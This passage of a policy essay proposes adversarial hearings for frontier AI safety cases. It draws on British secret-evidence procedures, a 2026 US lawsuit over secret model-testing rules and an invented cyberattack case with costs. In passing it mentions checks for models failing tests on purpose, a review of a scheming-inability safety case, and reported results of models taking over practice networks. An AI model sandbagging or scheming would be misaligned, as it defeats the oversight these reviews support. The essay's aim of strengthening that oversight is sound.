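In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords set a minimum standard of disclosure for cases about control orders, which restricted the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects. The government had to tell suspects enough about the allegations for them to give their special advocates effective instructions, even if that meant disclosing secrets. It then gave up some of the orders instead of revealing more. The standard doesn't apply to every case. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), a discrimination claim by an immigration officer, the Supreme Court decided that the claimant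 had no automatic right to as much information.

The lawyers who do this work have been among the procedure's strongest critics. In 2011 most of Britain's special advocates told the government that it was inherently unfair and opposed extending it to ordinary civil claims. Their opinion deserves serious attention because they had tried to make the procedure work.

Some planning inquiries can also use this procedure. Since 2004 the law has let a minister keep evidence about national security or the security of premises out of the public part of an inquiry, and let the attorney general appoint someone to represent the people excluded. A British-style inquiry can therefore include cleared advocates, although a model's architecture would not count as a matter of national security merely because it was valuable.

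At a hearing on AI, secrecy could lead the inspector to accept a bad safety case because nobody in the closed session understood it well enough to object. The challengers' own liberty would not be at stake. A cleared lawyer might notice that a survey answer was missing, but would probably need an engineer to explain why DeepMind's 11 awareness tests amounted to only about three. At the American cooling hearings, the challengers' lawyer asked useful questions because he could prepare them with scientists who had read the same documents.

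The obvious remedy is to clear the challengers' experts as well as their lawyers, and let them discuss the evidence with each other. METR's reviewers already work under a nondisclosure agreement, so companies can evidently share secrets with critics they trust. A hearing would have to make them share secrets with some critics they don't trust, with penalties for leaks. The inspector could also adopt the rule from *AF* and refuse to let a developer rely on important evidence unless it gave the other challengers enough information to respond.

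Security vetting can take months, which is longer than a typical model leads the index, so a pool of experts would have to be cleared before a dispute arose and kept ready. Buhl and colleagues list related tasks for governments that want to use safety cases, including setting up a body that can receive them securely and finding ways to involve third parties. With those preparations, secrecy limits who can attend parts of a hearing, but the hearing can still take place.

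### When the rules are secret too

An American lawsuit in 2026 concerned a more basic kind of secrecy. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examine their models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated similar agreements, and that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Within a week the Commerce Department had removed details of the new agreements from its website without immediately explaining why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

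On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing models before their public release. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that the government had classified the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier, but not the framework itself. The government still did not publish the framework.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued in federal court in Washington on 1 September, according to *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026). The organisation's own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), describes the suit as an attempt to enforce a request for information. Protect Democracy named four federal bodies and asked for the framework, the participants' identities, the terms they had accepted and the rules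 on access to models. A White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* replied that the government was not going to broadcast everything that happened to be unclassified.

The suit led the government to release 132 pages of records by 15 September, though Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

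The lawsuit concerns access to documents, so a victory for Protect Democracy would not establish whether the government's tests are any good. But it does show that a hearing could not work without a public rule for passing the tests. Suppose such a rule requires a model to withstand at least 95 of 100 practice attacks. A challenger who has read only a summary of the attacks can still argue that 95 is too low or that the attacks are too easy. If the rule is secret along with the details of the attacks, the challenger cannot tell whether the developer met it or whether anyone should accept it.

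The government has a good reason to keep the practice attacks secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to fail them. That reason does not apply to the pass mark, the legal authority for the tests or the name of the person who decides. A Sizewell-style inquiry can work with some secret evidence, but it needs a public pass mark. If the pass mark were secret, a cleared advocate could confirm in a closed session that a model had met it, but the public would still not know how much risk the government had accepted on their behalf.

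## What a hearing on an AI safety case would look like

The hypothetical procedure below combines parts of older hearings and newer reviews that nobody has tried together. It assumes that the government has already published how much risk it will accept. It also assumes a panel of one lawyer and two scientists, with the parties nominating candidates as they did for the aspartame board.

### Opening the hearing

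A hearing could be triggered by a release, a model reaching a stated level of ability, or a request from an outside body. Release dates are easy to check but a poor guide to risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, under the same name, that solved a practice network no model had solved before. An ability threshold tracks risk more closely, but the developer can dispute whether its model has crossed it. An outside body should therefore be able to request a hearing too, as Anthropic's Trust can request a review. The rules could limit that body to two requests a year for each developer, to stop it from using them to hold up releases.

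The hearing's time limit should not start until the developer has filed a finished safety case. Layfield never received one at Sizewell. The panel could take three days to check that the case defines its terms, and return it if it doesn't. The developer could end the resulting delay by finishing the document.

Next, the panel would choose the questions after a day of argument. If the developer chose them, it could leave out its weakest point. If challengers could raise anything, the hearing might grow as Ontario Hydro's did. Narrow questions kept the American cooling hearings manageable, but also meant they never settled whether reactors were safe. A compromise would let the challengers add one question over the developer's objection. The FDA's commissioner added the question about brain tumours against his own bureau's wishes, and the aspartame board refused approval because of it.

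Disclosure could cover a file that the developer selects, everything it has, or whatever the challengers choose from an index. A selected file would probably omit documents like Rosen and Colmar's memorandum, from which the challengers learned whom to question about reactor cooling. If the developer disclosed everything, the challengers would have too much to read in a few weeks. An index works better, provided that the developer must also hand over complete test transcripts, results it left out of the case, and any internal dissent. But employees may put fewer doubts in writing if they expect an opponent to read them.

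Brundage and colleagues borrow two useful devices from other fields. A clean room, which companies use during mergers, lets named people study secret material in a sealed-off place or computer system. An adverse inference allows an auditor to count an unjustified refusal against the company. They also want developers to promise not to view or train on evaluators' tests without permission. Developers would need to promise challengers the same, or each test might be useless the next time.

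### Choosing and paying the challengers

Employees would be the cheapest challengers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that developers appoint internal experts who did not build the case to search it for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its argument. Employees know the system and can start at once, but their careers depend on the company. Opening the hearing to everyone would bring in more points of view, but it might also draw 100 parties, as in Ontario.

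Two outside teams would be a reasonable compromise, because a second team adds to the cost but may notice what the first misses. One could specialise in machine learning and the other in the kind of harm at issue, such as cyberattacks. A funding panel with no part in the decision would choose both teams from a pool of security-cleared people, using criteria like Ontario's.

A levy on all developers could fund the teams that challenge a safety case. Brundage and colleagues list industry levies, insurers and funds run by regulators as alternatives to payment by the company under audit, but they recommend none because there is little evidence on how well each works. A levy would stop a developer from choosing its critics or underfunding them, though the industry could still lobby to reduce the levy. The fund would pay the teams a fixed rate in advance, whatever the result.

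### From the counter-case to the questioning

The challengers should submit a written counter-case of perhaps 30 pages, stating which claim each defeater attacks and what evidence would answer it. The developer would then have to accept, amend or dispute each point. Responding in writing gives people time to check their answers, which is how Anthropic discovered that its first reply to METR about training pressure was wrong.

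But a developer can send a fluent reply that nobody at the company understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that AI-generated documents can look coherent without any human understanding behind them. This is a good reason to question people in person as well.

Each side could have eight hours of questioning over four days. The person presiding would stop the clock when a witness rambled, so that long answers didn't use up the questioner's time. The witnesses should include the people who ran the tests and the executive who will approve the release. Non-lawyers who have studied the evidence should be able to question witnesses themselves, as Daniel Ford did at Indian Point 2. A strict limit may cut off a promising line of questions, so the panel could grant extra time if a new document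 appears.

Barrett and colleagues divide a decision-maker's understanding into the abilities to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They have designed tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them. Prediction would suit a hearing particularly well. The panel could ask the executive to write down what a repeat test will show before anyone opens the results. One bad guess would prove little, but an executive who cannot make a guess is probably relying on other people's judgement.

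The panel would hold one of the four days in private, with the challengers' cleared experts present, and publish a summary that those experts had approved. The public would have to trust the experts, and developers would be tempted to move embarrassing evidence into the private session. The panel should therefore decide which evidence is heard in private.

### The finding and what follows

The panel should decide separately whether the developer has proved its claim and whether there is good evidence that the model is dangerous, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research. Each member would write down provisional answers before discussing the case. Both sides would then have two days to correct factual errors in the panel's draft, a step that the aspartame board skipped.

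A binding finding would give the hearing real force but leave a major decision to three unelected people. An advisory finding would keep a minister responsible, but the minister could ignore the finding or rework the evidence, as Hayes did with the rat studies. One solution is to let the minister decide how much risk to accept but require new evidence to overrule the panel's findings of fact.

The panel could also attach conditions that an inspector can check, like Layfield's on simulator training. But conditions can let the panel approve a case that has failed, with the missing evidence due after release. Each condition should therefore name a test, a deadline and the person who checks the result, and any evidence essential to the argument should be due before release.

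The finding would lapse after four months, or sooner if an event voided the case. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. A reopened hearing could take a week and deal only with the change. Anyone who asked to reopen a hearing would need new evidence, which would prevent repetition but could leave an old mistake in place.

### An invented claim about cyberattacks

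Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot carry out a multi-week cyberattack unaided. The developer builds its case on the pattern in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024). It describes an attack, chooses practice tasks that stand in for it, and shows that the model fails them.

The panel first has to settle the wording. "Multi-week" could refer to how long skilled people would need or how long the model would run, and a fast model might do weeks of human work in a day. The panel chooses human time and sets the minimum at 80 hours, or two working weeks. The developer offers this evidence:

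- The model failed all 20 attempts to take over a practice network that would take experts about 100 hours.
- Each attempt could use up to 20 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.
- Extra training on examples of successful hacking did not improve the results, which suggests that the model was not failing on purpose.

The challengers raise three defeaters.

**The tests stopped too early.** McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks and found that tests with a fixed limit on computing power can understate models' abilities more as the models improve, though the effect varied by task. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models got further in simulated attacks the more computing power they used, with no sign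 of levelling off.

A real test shows how much the limit could matter. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models took over a well-defended practice network in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 20 million would have stopped that run just over a quarter of the way through its tokens.

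**The failures were not independent.** All 20 attempts ended at the same login server. Even 20 independent failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If one obstacle stopped every attempt, the failures are even weaker evidence, because the model might do well once it got past that obstacle. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

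**The developer tested an earlier version.** The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed a 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. That difference could be chance. But the later version also completed the industrial network test in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version never did.

| Question from the challengers | Answer that would support the claim | Answer that would sink it |
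|---|---|---|
| Was the model still making progress when it reached the token limit? | No, and ten times more tokens made no difference | Yes, in most attempts |
| What happened when you started it beyond the login server? | It failed at several later steps | It finished the attack |
| Did you test the exact version and tools you plan to release? | Yes, and the records match | No, and nobody has repeated the tests |
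| What result would have made you withdraw the claim, and when did you write that down? | A stated score, recorded before the tests | Nobody had decided |

A bad answer to the second question would refute the claim only if getting past the server were easy. The last question tests the developer's reasoning more than the model, so a bad answer would weaken the case without refuting it.

Suppose the witnesses admit that the model was still making progress when it reached the limit and that they tested an earlier version. In their own tests, the challengers started the release version beyond the login server and gave it 200 million tokens. It took over the network in 2 of 10 runs. The developer replies that the challengers gave it a head start and that nobody was defending the network.

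Both replies are fair. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar point, saying AISI's result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The developer should also be able to question the challengers about their tests. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router gave the models in AISI's test a better starting position than AISI intended.

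The panel might then find:

- The developer has not shown that the model cannot carry out the attack.
- The challengers have not shown that it can do so against a defended network.
- Until the developer meets the next condition, only vetted customers may use the model, with its cyber safeguards on.
- An independent tester must run the release version 30 times on each of two unfamiliar networks, with at least 200 million tokens per run. Any complete takeover returns the case to the panel.
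- The safeguards must stay on even if the model fails every run.

The last condition is necessary because 60 independent failures are still consistent with a success rate of about 5%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20). Testing alone cannot show that the model is unable to carry out the attack, so the developer also needs to show that its safeguards work.

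### Eight weeks and two million dollars

The hearing could follow this calendar:

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer files its case, the panel fixes the questions, and the funding panel chooses the teams |
| 2 to 4 | The challengers study the evidence, repeat tests and write the counter-case |
| 5 | The developer replies |
| 6 | The parties question witnesses |
| 7 and 8 | The panel drafts its finding, takes corrections and publishes |

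A six-week version would allow two weeks for the counter-case and one for the finding. A ten-week version would allow four weeks for the counter-case and two for the reply.

The hearing schedule leaves time to repeat tests but not to build new ones. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A public body would therefore have to keep several unused practice networks in reserve. Without them, the challengers would have to reuse the developer's tests or use easier ones.

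The budget below uses assumed day rates and 20 working days per person-month. DeepMind's reviewers spent about four person-months on one round of criticism, so each challenger team gets six person-months to allow time for repeat tests and the hearing.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers' experts | Two teams, six person-months each, $1,500 a day | $360,000 |
| Challengers' lawyers | 50 days at $2,000 | $100,000 |
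| Developer's experts | Eight person-months at $2,500 a day | $400,000 |
| Developer's lawyers | 50 days at $4,000 | $200,000 |
| Panel and staff | 90 days at $2,000 and 80 days at $1,000 | $260,000 |
| Rooms, security and transcripts | Fixed sum | $150,000 |
| Computing for repeat tests | 100 runs of a billion tokens at $2.30 per million | $230,000 |
| Contingency | 20% | $340,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,040,000** |

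The computing price comes from Help Net Security's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run cost $168. At that model's speed, a run of a billion tokens would take about nine days, so challengers who ran many at once could finish within three weeks. If the disputed model cost ten times as much to run, the total would more than double. The budget leaves out the cost of building the practice networks.

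Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more extensive one $1 million or more. Excluding the cost of the developer's own staff and lawyers, the hearing would cost about $1.3 million, close to the estimate for the more extensive audit.

The hearing would be cheap compared with developing a model. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The hearing would cost about 5% of the GPT-4 estimate and 0.2% of $1 billion.

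Delay could cost a developer far more than the hearing itself. Suppose a company has $20 billion in annual revenue and expects a new model to raise that by 10%. Waiting eight weeks would cost it about $300 million in sales, or 150 times the hearing's budget. A developer would therefore have good reason to file its case before finishing its other release preparations, and to pay for enough staff to answer quickly.

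### Before every release, or twice a year

A government could hold a hearing before each major release, or a standing hearing once or twice a year on arguments that several developers share. The table assumes that four developers each release a major model about every ten weeks and that a standing hearing costs twice as much as a release hearing.

| | Hearing before each release | Standing hearing twice a year |
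|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model, its tools and its safeguards | A shared test, type of monitor or form of argument |
| Hearings a year | About 20 | 2 |
| Annual cost | About $41 million | About $8 million |
| Delay to a release | Up to eight weeks | None, unless the government orders it |
| Likely blind spot | Mistakes that every developer makes | Faults in one model or one company |

Finding enough people may be harder than finding the money. Twenty release hearings would take 240 person-months of work from the challengers' experts, or 20 people working full time for a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff, and that specialised evaluation organisations together had only a few hundred people working on frontier AI.

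A standing hearing could decide, for example, how many tokens a cyber test should allow. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of limits and comparing models over the same range. If the panel agreed, a developer would only have to show that it had followed the recommendation, instead of arguing about the method before every release. Companies that build products on frontier models could also use the findings. Barrett and colleagues say these customers would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models, which developers do not currently supply.

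But a standing hearing would not have revealed that all 20 attempts in the invented example ended at the same server, nor would it show whether a company had tested the right version. It is more practical to hold standing hearings regularly and save release hearings for cases that use an argument the standing panel has rejected or never considered. A large jump in ability should also trigger a release hearing, since the two OpenAI models succeeded on Zero Energy after the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt.

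### How it could fail

| Failure | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| A party uses delay as a tactic | It raises points late that it could have raised in writing, or asks for more time whenever a deadline approaches |
| Challengers depend on developers for access or jobs | They drop serious objections without new evidence, or join the developer soon afterwards |
| Lawyers coach witnesses to say nothing | Several witnesses use the same phrases, and nobody will predict a test result |
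| The more persuasive side beats the correct one | Later tests contradict the panel, usually in favour of the side with the better speakers |
| Developers publish less for fear of attack | Public safety cases become shorter, contain fewer numbers or stop appearing |

Dependence on developers may be the hardest of these to detect. A rule against working for the developer for a year or two would help, but in such a small field it might discourage the best people from taking part. The funding panel could at least publish the teams' financial ties and past employers. It could also check whether the challengers had dropped objections after private contact with the developer.

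Before relying on a panel, the government could test whether persuasive advocates can convince it of something wrong. Researchers could write one practice safety case with a serious hidden flaw and another without one, then see whether the panel could tell them apart. If the panel often sided with the better speaker even when the other side had the better argument, the government would need to change the format or the panel.

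*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that its own criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases. Hearings would increase that risk if only companies that had published a case could face them. The duty to file a case should therefore depend on the model's abilities, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding one. The panel should also treat a weakness the developer admits more leniently than one the challengers uncover.

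### Compulsion and agreement

To run the full procedure, a panel would need legal powers to:

- order companies to produce documents and give access to models;
- summon current and former employees, and question them under oath;
- protect witnesses from dismissal, and from being sued for breaking confidentiality agreements;
- punish false evidence and leaks; and
- make a developer wait for the finding, or have a minister do so.

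The European Commission already has some of these powers. In Britain, the Inquiries Act 2005 lets the chair of an inquiry compel evidence, but ministers can set up an inquiry under the Act only for events that have caused or could cause public concern. An attack by an AI model would probably qualify, but a routine check before a release might not. A British panel would also struggle to enforce orders for evidence from staff and records in California.

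A developer could agree by contract to much of the rest. It could pay into the fund, open a clean room, release employees from confidentiality agreements for the hearing, give up any veto over the finding, and let the panel draw an adverse inference if it refused to answer. It could even promise to delay a release until the panel reported. A standing hearing would be the easiest version to try by contract, because no single company would have to put its next model at risk.

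The developer might prefer to break the agreement and pay damages if the evidence was bad enough for the company. The agreement also could not force former employees to testify or bind a competitor that had refused to sign. A voluntary hearing could show whether the questioning finds anything useful, but it could not make a company produce a document it was determined to hide.
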